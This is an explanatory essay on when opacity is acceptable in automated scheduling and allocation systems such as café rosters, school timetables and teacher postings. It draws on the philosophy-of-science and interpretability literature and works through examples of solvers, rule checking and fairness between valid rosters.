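# When opacity is acceptable in automated decision-making: simple tasks, scheduling and allocation

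## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what makes a task simple?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a bank lends, which label a photograph gets, or which teacher takes which class in which room. Much of it is routine planning. Schools, hospitals, bus companies and shops use *scheduling systems* to decide who or what is where, and when. Public bodies use *allocation systems* to decide who gets a limited good, such as a school place. The people who rely on some of this software cannot trace its results back to reasons, which philosophers and computer scientists call *opacity*. Most debate about opacity concerns weighty predictions, such as those behind credit scores and bail decisions. A common view is that opacity does no harm in timetables, photo labels and sports fixtures, because the results are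 good and the task is simple.

That view leans on two loose words. "Opaque" leaves out to whom, and "simple" has at least three meanings that need not go together.

### Opaque to whom

The usual definition of opacity comes from a work in the philosophy of science, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys was writing about simulations that run too many calculations for anyone to follow. On this account, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result deserves belief. A timetabling program can therefore be opaque to a pupil but not to the engineer who wrote it, and it can become less opaque to a newcomer who spends a week with the code. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if human limits mean that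 person could never know all of its relevant elements.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that "relevant elements" is too vague. If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a competent person can know them all, but nobody can know every single addition, and it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. For example, a head teacher who knows a timetable's rules and aim, and knows that a program searched for the best fit, knows everything relevant on the coarse description and almost nothing on the fine one. Beisbart therefore treats opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree and, like Humphreys, defines it relative to a person. Combining these views gives a workable definition of opacity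 as the degree to which a given person cannot know how a system reached its result.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* lists three reasons people end up in that position, which Vaassen restates in plain terms. An institution may keep quiet about how its system works, or about using one at all. The person asking may lack the training to follow the explanation. Or the method may be so complex that even experts cannot fully understand it. A philosopher's blog essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. The essay treats opacity from complexity as a variant of what Humphreys described.

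Disclosure ends secrecy, and a clear explanation helps people who lack technical skill, but neither does much about complexity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when an institution could find out its reasons but does not share them, as when a manager will not tell a barista what the roster software takes into account. "Standard" opacity means that even experts do not know how the output came about, and "deep" opacity is the kind that no expert could remove. Müller considers standard opacity specific to machine learning, in which programs extract their own patterns from data, but this seems too narrow given how scheduling software works.

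### Inside a scheduling system

A typical scheduling system combines hard rules, an objective and a solver. *Hard rules* are conditions that every schedule must meet. The *objective* is the quantity the software tries to maximise or minimise, such as cost. The *solver* searches for the schedule that does best on the objective while meeting the hard rules. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as assigning values to a set of variables, each representing a concrete choice, to minimise a function $f_0$ while satisfying every constraint $f_i \le 0$.

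*Incorporating Machine Learning to Evaluate Solutions to the University Course Timetabling Problem* (2020) lists hard rules from a 2007 timetabling competition. A room cannot hold two lectures in the same period, a lecturer cannot teach two courses at once or teach when unavailable, and courses in the same curriculum must fall in different periods. Wishes, such as a compact day, are *soft constraints*, which the solver may break for a penalty. Dennis Holm, of the Technical University of Denmark, calls a timetable feasible if it satisfies all the hard rules and measures its quality by the soft ones it violates. Someone has to set the penalties, as in *Automated timetabling for small colleges and high schools using huge integer programs* (2016), where a person chooses the weights in the objective that determine whose wishes the solver overrides first.

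Suppose a café has ten staff and twenty shifts a week. Let $x_{w,s}$ equal 1 if worker $w$ takes shift $s$ and 0 otherwise, which gives 200 yes-or-no variables. The staffing rule, $\sum_w x_{w,s} \ge n_s$, requires at least $n_s$ workers on shift $s$. A rest rule, $x_{w,\text{close}} + x_{w,\text{open}} \le 1$, stops anyone from closing one night and opening the next morning. The objective is the wage bill, $\sum_{w,s} c_{w,s}\,x_{w,s}$, where $c_{w,s}$ is the cost of putting worker $w$ on shift $s$. The whole model fits on one page, and a shift manager could learn to read it in an afternoon.

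There are $2^{200}$ ways to fill in the variables, about $10^{60}$, so no solver tries them all. A common method first allows fractional values, so that a worker may take 0.4 of a shift. No real roster can cost less than the cheapest solution to this easier problem. The solver then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem into two branches, one where the worker takes the shift and one where the worker doesn't. It repeats this on each branch, discarding any whose cheapest fractional solution costs at least as much as the best roster found so far. When no branches remain, that roster is optimal.

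The solver leaves a very long record of discarded branches. Nobody reads it, and reading it would not tell the barista why she works on Sunday. If two rosters score equally well, the order in which the solver explored them may determine which one it returns, and then there is no further reason to find. Real problems are also far bigger than the café's. *Introducing Individuality into Students' High School Timetables* (2024) reports models of German schools with millions of variables and constraints, allows up to six hours of computing for each, and notes that schools will often wait hours or even days.

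The program in the café example doesn't learn from data, yet the engineer who wrote it cannot follow its search. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization*, observe that optimal solutions are frequently "not comprehensible to humans". A mathematical proof can establish that a solution is optimal, but it means little to a non-expert. Müller could reply that the engineer knows the rules and the objective, and that these are what matter. This again raises Beisbart's difficulty about which elements are relevant, and the answer depends on what someone wants explained. The rules and the objective explain why the roster is acceptable, but not why this barista has the Sunday shift. Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that researchers have studied such cases far less than machine learning.

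Other scheduling systems give the solver a forecast learned from past data. A café's software may forecast customers per hour from past sales and use the result to set $n_s$, the number of staff needed. A clinic's software may predict which patients will miss their appointments and double-book those slots. The solver treats the forecast as given, so a schedule based on a bad forecast still meets every rule as written. The manager faces two sources of opacity, the search and the forecast, and explaining one does not explain the other.

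### Who needs to know what

Opacity is relative to a person, so it matters who is involved with the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles, including the system's creators and the people whose data trained it. For schedules and allocations, three positions matter most. The *user* is the person or organisation that chooses to run the system and acts on its output, such as a school district or a shift manager. Tomsett and colleagues divide this position between operators, who enter the data and receive the results, and executors, who make the decision. The *decision subject* is the person whose time, work or access the output determines, whether or not she chose the system. The *overseer* is anyone responsible for checking the system, inside or outside the organisation.

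One person can hold several roles. A driver with a route-planning app operates it, decides on the route and then drives it, so it is mainly up to her whether the app's opacity is acceptable. With a café's staff roster, different people hold these roles. The manager needs to know what the software aims at and when to override it. The barista may be curious about her shifts, or may want to challenge or change them, the two motives that Tomsett and colleagues give for decision subjects. An overseer needs to see how the system treats everybody, which takes records that neither a manager nor a barista would normally ask for. These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders who fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Similarly, a café owner might worry that staff who learn exactly how the software handles "unavailable" entries will use them to avoid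 Saturday shifts.

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about what they would want to know as the subjects of an automated decision. They recruited participants through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each participant considered either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care, and could question a researcher about it before deciding whether it should be adopted. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. The sample is small and neither system makes schedules. Still, no account of how a solver works could answer a question about the intentions behind it.

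People also ask for explanations that differ in scope. An *explanation of the rule* describes how the system treats everyone, such as "Saturdays rotate unless too few trained closers are free." An *explanation of the outcome* describes why one person got a particular result rather than another, such as "You have this Saturday because both of the other closers are on leave." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi make a similar distinction between "system functionality" and "specific decisions" in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They add that only the system's functionality can be explained before a decision, because there is no outcome yet. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish "standards clarity" from "outcome explanation" for an algorithm that divides goods among a group.

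Wachter and colleagues allow an exception when a model is very simple and the institution discloses it fully. A person could then, in principle, predict the reasons for her own result. That might work for a basic credit score, but it mostly fails for a roster, because each person's shifts depend on everyone else's availability and a full explanation to one barista may reveal a colleague's leave.

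A true answer is not always an explanation. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a bank customer who learns only that the algorithm returned a "no". That may be a reason, they argue, but an explanation has to suit the purpose of the question and leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) reports, from older research, that stakeholders care more about why planning software recommends an action than about how it found the solution. This favors scheduling software, because its search for a solution is the part nobody can follow.

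Lera-Leri and colleagues show how to use a solver to explain an outcome without retracing the search. In one of their test cases, software plans a student's degree around the job she wants, and she might ask why it recommends cybersecurity instead of computational finance. Their method adds her alternative to the model as a rule and looks for a plan at least as good as the original. If none exists, it extracts a minimal set of rules that cannot all hold at once. A language model then turns that set into sentences, for example that the finance course is an elective whose skills are irrelevant to her chosen job.

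### Three meanings of "simple"

People who excuse opacity because a task is simple may mean that mistakes do little harm, that the result is easy to check, or that someone can write down all the rules. A *low-stakes task* is one in which mistakes do little harm and people can undo them. A *low-complexity task* is one in which someone can write down all the rules and aims, and the result is easy to check.

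| Task | Are mistakes cheap? | Is the result easy to check? | Can someone write the rules down in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo labeller | Yes, in a family album | Yes, at a glance | No |
| Class timetable | Before term, yes; later, less so | For clashes, yes; for whether a better one exists, no | Mostly, though omissions happen |
| Barista's shift roster | For the café, often; for the barista, not always | For staffing and rest, yes; for fairness, no | Only in part |
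| Teacher's posting | No | With everyone's data, yes; for the teacher alone, no | Yes, if posts go by published points |

Engineers train photo labellers on examples because nobody can write out the rules for recognising a dog in a picture. Photo labelling is the most familiar "simple" task, but it isn't simple in the sense of following rules that someone could write down. It counts as simple because anyone can see a wrong label, and a wrong label in an album hardly matters. If the police use the same labeller to search for a suspect, the labels are no harder to check, but mistakes matter much more.

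Even in timetabling, which seems to have complete rules, it is easy to leave one out when writing them down. *Educational Timetabling* (2022) describes a competition set of 30 university problems from ten institutions, all in standard data files. *Automated timetabling for small colleges and high schools using huge integer programs* describes a full problem that was regularly being solved in four hours when its developers noticed they had left out the rule that a classroom holds one lecture at a time. Adding the rule increased the solving time to between 20 and 40 hours. Two classes in one room are easy to spot in a timetable, but a missing rule about, say, a teacher's walk between distant buildings could go unnoticed until the first week of term.

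With a roster, the user is the café and the decision subject is the barista. One badly placed shift is a minor problem for the café, which can fix it with a phone call. The barista may lose a day's pay or have to find childcare overnight, and a better roster the next week does not make up for that. The roster's rules are also incomplete, though a timetable's need not be, because the software has no field for the colleague she cannot work with or the bus that stops running at eleven.

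Assigning teachers to posts is almost the reverse of labelling photos. An education ministry that ranks teachers by points and fills posts in that order can publish the entire procedure, and an auditor with all the applications can rerun it. But a teacher has only her own file, so she cannot check the result herself. If the ministry has made a mistake, she may have moved her family across the country before anyone finds it.

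## Why might a system that performs well need no explanation?

In a blog post, the technology vendor Eviden makes the popular form of the argument but offers no evidence for it. Eviden suggests that teachers who are happy with a lesson plan don't need to know why Mrs. Willis teaches music on a Wednesday afternoon. Nobody needs to know why a program labelled a cat as a cat, it argues, because anyone can look at the picture. Similarly, a football association that likes the date of Liverpool against Manchester United doesn't need to know why the program scheduled it for December. Eviden also considers mistakes a minor concern, since unhappy teachers "can simply run the algorithm again" and a person can always move a match.

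Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's results are good.
2. People can know that the results are good without knowing how the system reached them.
3. The occasional bad result does little harm, and someone can put it right.
4. Insisting on an explanation would make the results worse.
5. Nobody needs reasons for a result except as a way of making sure that it is good.

The post argues for premises 1 to 3 and assumes premise 5. Premise 4 comes from a debate about medicine, and it strengthens the conclusion because demanding explanations does harm if they make results worse.

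Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make the argument more carefully in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They hold that a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. An ad server meets the first condition because its mistakes do little harm. Mistakes in collision avoidance can do serious harm, so only thorough testing can justify that system's opacity. The blog post does not separate the two conditions, so a timetable can seem to meet both when nobody has shown that it meets either.

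### What counts as a good result

Whether a system performs well depends on who chooses the measure. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* observes that people have traditionally judged algorithms by metrics that the designers chose, such as predictive accuracy. In scheduling, the metric is the objective the system optimizes, and a small change to it can change whether a timetable counts as good.

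Suppose a school has 40 teachers and two candidate timetables. Timetable A leaves two teachers with ten idle periods a week each and the other 38 with none. Timetable B leaves 24 teachers with one idle period each. If the objective is to minimize total idle periods, A is better, with 20 against 24. If it is to minimize the most idle periods any one teacher has, B is better, with one against ten. Depending on the objective, a solver could return either timetable with a valid proof that it is optimal. Whether the timetable works for the teachers then depends on which teachers are asked, and the pupils may disagree with them.

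Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to *incompleteness*, meaning that the formal version of a problem leaves out something that matters. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can measure that uncertainty and reason about it, whereas incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured.

A café's scheduling software can have both problems. If it forecasts 60 customers an hour, give or take ten, the manager can work out how often she will be short of staff and decide whether to pay for another barista. But the forecast's margin of error doesn't cover facts the software has no field for, such as that two of the staff cannot yet run the coffee machine alone. The software can put both trainees on the same Saturday morning and still give the roster a perfect score.

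Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which incompleteness arises. One is scientific understanding, where people want knowledge but cannot fully state what would count as knowledge, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. Schools seldom face this problem, although a head teacher who wonders whether a third science lab would end the Friday timetable clashes wants something similar. Another is safety, where nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A school can inspect the whole timetable before term starts, but a bus company that reroutes its fleet every morning cannot test its software in advance against every combination of breakdowns and closed roads.

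Ethics is a third source, since a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may appear that nobody thought to rule out. A roster might give most late shifts to staff without children because they enter fewer restrictions. A fourth is mismatched objectives, where the software optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a clinical system that aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. A café that minimises its wage bill may find its lowest-paid and least experienced staff on its busiest shift. Finally, two well-defined aims may compete in ways that nobody fully understands beforehand, as privacy and prediction quality do. Timetablers face this whenever they weigh the penalty for a gap in a teacher's day against the penalty for a change of room, usually before seeing a resulting timetable.

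By this standard most real schedules are incomplete, and the popular argument looks weak. But Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible, and not every explanation of a schedule would do so. A barista who read a plain list of the rules and the objective might notice that the field for trainees was missing, which a full account of the solver's search would not reveal. Incompleteness is therefore a good reason to disclose the rules and the objective, but little reason to worry about the search.

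### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Premise 2 has the most developed philosophical defence, called *computational reliabilism*. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from a sceptical worry about computer simulations. If scientists could justifiably believe a result only after surveying every step that led to it, they could not justifiably believe most of the results computers produce. Durán and Formanek answer with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

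Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine may taste no better than a lucky cup from a bad one, but only the reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely. Durán and Formanek apply this to computing. They argue that if a person believes something because of a reliable computer simulation, the belief is justified, even if the person doesn't know how the simulation works. On this view, a head teacher could justifiably believe that a timetable has no clashes just because it came from software that reliably avoids them.

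Showing that $m$ is reliable is the difficult part, and Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence for it. The strongest is *verification and validation*. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation checks that the model fits the world. A school can verify a timetable with a short second program that looks for double-booked rooms. To validate the model, someone has to visit the rooms and check which ones have a piano.

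*Robustness analysis* involves checking whether differently built models agree. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two epidemic simulations: one modelled the Italian population individual by individual, and the other divided it into a grid of cells. If several solvers, working from differently written models of one school, all schedule music for Wednesday, the cause is probably the school's rooms and staff rather than the order in which one solver searched. The remaining sources are the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

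Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, whose theory does not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. They require a researcher who trusts a verification procedure to have reasons for trusting it. Otherwise a simulation could pass as sound even though a faulty random-number generator had produced its starting positions. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Even so, their requirement means that "it has always worked" does not support premise 2 unless somebody can say what they checked and why the check is a good one.

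In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general and sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge and practice, and the testing and debate through which communities come to accept a system. His main example, which he thinks nobody should trust, is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, the score fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not an artefact of the method.

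Durán, a leading defender of opaque systems, argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to knowledge of either. He adds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but of how the algorithm would tend to perform, so a high score is not enough to make a result trustworthy.

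One objection to Durán is that he can dismiss the face classifier only because he knows it judges people by their faces, which is a fact about how the system works. He could reply that knowing a system's inputs and categories is much less than tracing how it gets from one to the other. That reply seems fair, and it suits scheduling well, because an overseer can read the rules and the objective and judge whether they are right without following the search. But the reply also means that computational reliabilism excuses less opacity than it first appears to.

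In the latest restatement, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) say that a person may accept an output as adequate for a task if and only if the process behind it is reliable for that task. The process can include the human who works with the software, and the person accepting its output can be an affected third party, such as a patient or a student. Reliability comes in degrees, and good averages can hide failures in subgroups, so they also want results broken down by group, incident reports, and clear communication when the software changes.

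Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, doubts that reliability can settle whom to trust. It can be measured across the whole population, in one community, within a protected group or among patients with one disease, and the results may differ. There may be no obvious reason to prefer any one level. Hatherley is discussing doctors and diagnostic software, but the same problem arises with staff rosters. Software might beat a human manager on average across a chain of 300 cafés but do worse than the manager in the one café near a stadium. Breaking the results down, as Ferrario and colleagues recommend, would reveal the difference, but somebody would still have to decide, on grounds other than reliability, which group's results count most.

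The radio telescopes that produced the first pictures of black holes collect data so sparse and noisy that many very different images fit them. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can trust opaque machine learning to produce these images, but only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the machine learning explainable. They add that if this works for black holes, it plausibly works in many easier settings.

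An independent check also exposes a system that gets good results for bad reasons. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warn that a model may learn to recognise cars by the highway behind them. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a real case, a pneumonia detector that did very well until researchers tried it on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise images from an X-ray machine in an intensive care unit full of high-risk patients.

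A solver does not learn from examples, so it cannot go wrong in quite this way, though a forecast that feeds it can. The independent checks available for a schedule depend on the claim being checked. A short program can check that no room has two classes at once. A proof, or failing that a second solver, can support the claim that no cheaper roster exists. The customer forecast can be compared with next week's till receipts. The only independent check on whether the roster suits the people on it is to ask them.

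### Whether mistakes are cheap

The blog post's remedy of running the algorithm again is weaker than it looks, even for schedules, where Premise 3 seems safest. Given the same data, rules and objective, a solver will often return the same timetable, or a different one with the same score. If the timetable is bad because a rule is missing, the next one may well be bad too. Running the algorithm again helps only if somebody changes the data, rules or objective, and to know what to change they need some idea of what went wrong. A football association that moves a match by hand has the same problem, since the new date may break a rule that the original schedule satisfied.

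The mistakes are also not always minor. Ross (2022) agrees in *AI and the expert* that opacity does not matter where the consequences are trivial, as in pure entertainment. But Ross defines harm broadly enough to include lost opportunities, and asks for special care wherever a decision could substantially affect someone's welfare, even if there is no question of bias. By that standard, opacity is clearly acceptable for a family's photo album but probably not for the barista's roster.

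Scheduling errors can also accumulate in a way that photo-labeling errors usually don't. The blog post points out that nobody loses a job if a model labels one cat in every hundred as a dog. But a solver that receives the same staff records every Monday may make the same slightly bad choice about the same person each time, and fifty slightly bad weeks are worse when they all fall on one barista than when they are spread across fifty. Because each mistake does the user little harm and is easy to undo on its own, nobody has much reason to look for the pattern.

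Premise 3 does hold for a draft timetable. Before a school publishes it, someone can fix a clash in an hour, and the school can try ten versions.

### The price of an explanation

The blog post opposes black boxes in healthcare because errors there can kill. The philosopher Alex John London reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the same reason. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) describes the common expectation that experts can justify their recommendations with a model of the causes at work and the principles of their field. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and lithium has stabilised moods for half a century although nobody is sure why.

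London argues that what matters to patients is that a treatment works. He assumes that the most accurate machine learning methods tend to be the hardest to understand, so preferring simpler ones reduces accuracy and therefore harms health. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients offset that risk. His argument applies even when mistakes do serious harm, and it gets stronger as the stakes rise, provided that somebody has tested the system against outcomes that matter.

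Performance is harder to measure independently in scheduling than in medicine. A trial of aspirin can count headaches, which don't depend on the researchers' opinion of the drug. Few schools have a comparable measure for a timetable. They have the objective that someone wrote for the solver, and a high score on it shows only that the solver met that objective well.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes premise 4, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. An *interpretable* model, in her sense, has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the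 algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when the team could interpret the results, because they then found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, which creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, the chance that a form contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent.

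*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that simple models cannot adequately handle many interesting real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever produces the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that supposedly interpretable models need explaining too. Rudin concedes part of the first objection, saying that a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box might exist, though she has not met one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, says that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, but finds no evidence that interpretability in general does.

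Rudin's evidence is about prediction, so in a scheduling system it applies only to the forecasts. It fits them well, since past sales by weekday and missed appointments by clinic are the kind of structured data she describes. A café or clinic that buys an opaque forecasting model should probably check whether a simple one works as well.

Her evidence does not cover the solver's search, where the trade-off is different and the user can measure it. Suppose a rotation that every barista understands costs $4,200 a week in wages and the solver's best roster costs $4,000. The transparent method costs $200 a week more, or 5 per cent, and the owner can decide whether it is worth that. In a large hospital the gap might be far wider, or a simple rotation might break the hard rules. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some schedules, and a user who has not tried a simple method does not know whether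 it is true of theirs.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) raise a different objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that patients may not benefit from a more accurate black box, because doctors have to interpret its output and act on it. They cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are more likely to do this when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate system may therefore do more good if doctors understand and follow it but ignore the more accurate one. On this view, a blanket preference for accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice.

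Some broader evidence also suggests that an accurate system does not necessarily improve decisions. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often outperformed people working alone, but on average did not outperform whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Explanations did not reliably close this gap, which counts against assuming that interpretability would.

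London can answer that his charge of prejudice applies only where no other benefit makes up for the loss of accuracy, and that better use by doctors would be such a benefit. Both sides can then agree to compare patients' outcomes in actual use, and disagree only about what those comparisons will show. A roster can be judged the same way. If managers distrust the solver's $4,000 roster and rewrite a third of it every week, its true cost is the cost of the rewritten version plus the managers' time.

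Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a reasoner came to a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. Given the rules and the objective, a proof that a roster is optimal justifies the roster without explaining how the system found it.

### Human deciders are opaque too

Premise 5 treats reasons as a means to good results. Whether people are owed reasons even for a correct decision is partly a question about legitimacy. In 2019 the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that the need for reasons comes from the decision, not the machine. If turning down a loan calls for reasons, it does so whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. If labelling a cat does not call for reasons, a program that does it needs no explanation.

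Ross reports that Robbins accepts opaque systems in "neutral" contexts and rejects them in "morally sensitive" ones, where a decision could do harm and might rest on inappropriate considerations. Scheduling software can meet this standard more easily than most systems if the roster comes only from written rules and an objective, because an overseer can read those and see whether they include anything improper. Reading them is not enough when the software also uses a forecast. Ross notes that an opaque model can combine seemingly innocent facts, such as a postal code and a university, into something close to a judgement about race. A clinic that double-books patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments could act on such a judgement without anyone intending it.

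It is also unclear how much counts as one decision. Giving a barista one Saturday shift seems neutral, but giving her forty in a year may not be, even though nobody decided to give her that many.

If the kind of decision determines whether reasons are needed, asking more of software than of people looks inconsistent. John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that many proposed rules do this by holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than necessary. They observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A head teacher who builds the timetable by hand may sincerely say that music is on Wednesday because the hall was free, when in fact music was the last lesson left to place.

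Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may well be a double standard, but that the higher standard for AI is appropriate. Scheduling gives their view some support. A flaw in popular software affects every school that uses it, whereas a head teacher's odd habits affect only one. It is also often easier to get an explanation from software, because an engineer can add a rule, run the solver again and see what changes, while nobody can rerun a head teacher's week with one fact changed. That ease makes it easier to defend asking more of the software.

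Hatherley and colleagues argue that the comparison with people is a reason not to ban all opaque systems, since nobody proposes to ban doctors. But it does not show that an opaque system is as good as an understandable one when both are available.

Ross thinks that both sides of the double-standard debate should compare automated systems with human experts, which neither side does. People reasonably evacuate their homes on a meteorologist's word without understanding the forecast. Ross argues that transparency is mostly a stand-in for trustworthiness, so opacity may be acceptable even when the stakes are high, if people can establish trustworthiness in some other way.

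The comparison is limited because another meteorologist can follow a meteorologist's reasoning and say when it is wrong, even if the family leaving home cannot. Ross acknowledges that there may be nobody who can do this for very complex models. Experts can check a roster's rules and objective if the vendor gives them access, but checking the search itself requires a proof or another solver.

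## Can people judge a schedule without knowing how it was made?

Someone with a list of the rules can check whether a timetable follows them without knowing how the software searched. However, she may not be able to tell from the timetable alone whether a better one exists or whether this one is fair to the people on it. This makes a timetable harder to judge than a photograph labelled "cat", which she can check at a glance.

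### Twelve Sundays

Suppose six café workers cover twelve Sundays, one person each Sunday. Nobody may work two Sundays running or more than four in all. There are $6^{12}$ ways to assign one worker to each Sunday, about 2.2 billion. A manager could check any one of them against the rules with a pencil in a few minutes. The check takes 29 steps: twelve to see that each Sunday has exactly one worker, eleven to compare each Sunday with the next, and six to count each worker's total.

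| Sunday | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster A | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eve | Finn | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eve | Finn |
| Roster B | Ana | Ben | Carl | Ana | Ben | Dina | Ana | Ben | Eve | Ana | Ben | Finn |

Roster A gives everyone two Sundays. Roster B assigns Ana, Ben and one other person to each Sunday, so Ana and Ben work four Sundays each and the other four people work one each. Both rosters pass all 29 checks. If everyone earns the same, the rosters also cost the same.

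Lopsided rosters like B are common. About one in eight of the 2.2 billion assignments (276,417,600) pass every check. Somebody works four Sundays in 41 per cent of these valid rosters, while everybody works two in fewer than 1 per cent. A program that picked a valid roster at random would be about forty times as likely to give somebody four Sundays as to give everybody two. Real solvers don't pick at random, but nothing in these rules or in the wage bill favours Roster A.

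### Finding a roster and checking one

Anyone can solve the Sunday roster by going round the names in order, even though there are 2.2 billion possibilities. Nießen and Paschmanns (2024), in *The Days On Days Off Scheduling Problem*, prove that rotation finds a valid roster, if one exists, whenever the workers are interchangeable, each day needs a fixed number of them, and the rules set only upper limits, such as the most days a person may work in total or in a row. Rotation also keeps any two workers' totals within one day of each other, which is why Roster A is even.

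Nießen and Paschmanns show that rostering becomes *NP-complete* when the rules both cap the total days each person works and set a minimum number of working days in a row. The minimum might suit staff who travel to distant customers. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly. Such a method would also solve many other problems whose answers are easy to check.

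The proof treats the roster as a packing puzzle. Suppose two technicians must cover 22 working days, which fall into six blocks of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 days with a free day between blocks. Exactly one technician works each day, and each works in stretches of at least three days, up to 11 days in all. No block is long enough to split between them, so the scheduler must divide the blocks into two groups of exactly 11 days. That takes a minute here (3 + 3 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 4). With hundreds of technicians and blocks, finding a division could take longer than anyone can wait, but checking one would still only require adding up the days in each group.

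*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, says that researchers generally consider rostering hard in this sense, although some versions without a particular class of rules are quick to solve. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) shows how quickly the difficulty can grow with problem size. In single-day tests, the solver finished all five runs at the smallest size and three of five at the next, but ran out of time in all five at the third.

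Checking a timetable is easier than making one, and timetabling researchers take advantage of this. *Educational Timetabling* reports that false results were a significant risk in the field, mainly in its early years, and recommends public *solution checkers*, programs that test a timetable against the rules and recompute its score. The organisers of a 2024 hospital scheduling competition supplied one that covers nine hard rules and eight kinds of penalty. A checker can expose a false claim about a timetable without any information about how the timetable was made, so an opaque method does no harm when the question is whether a schedule keeps its written rules.

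### Valid is not the same as best

Validity is a property of a single roster, but calling a roster the best means comparing it with every other valid roster, including those nobody has produced. The manager who receives Roster B has no Roster A to compare it with, and none of the 29 checks would help her find one.

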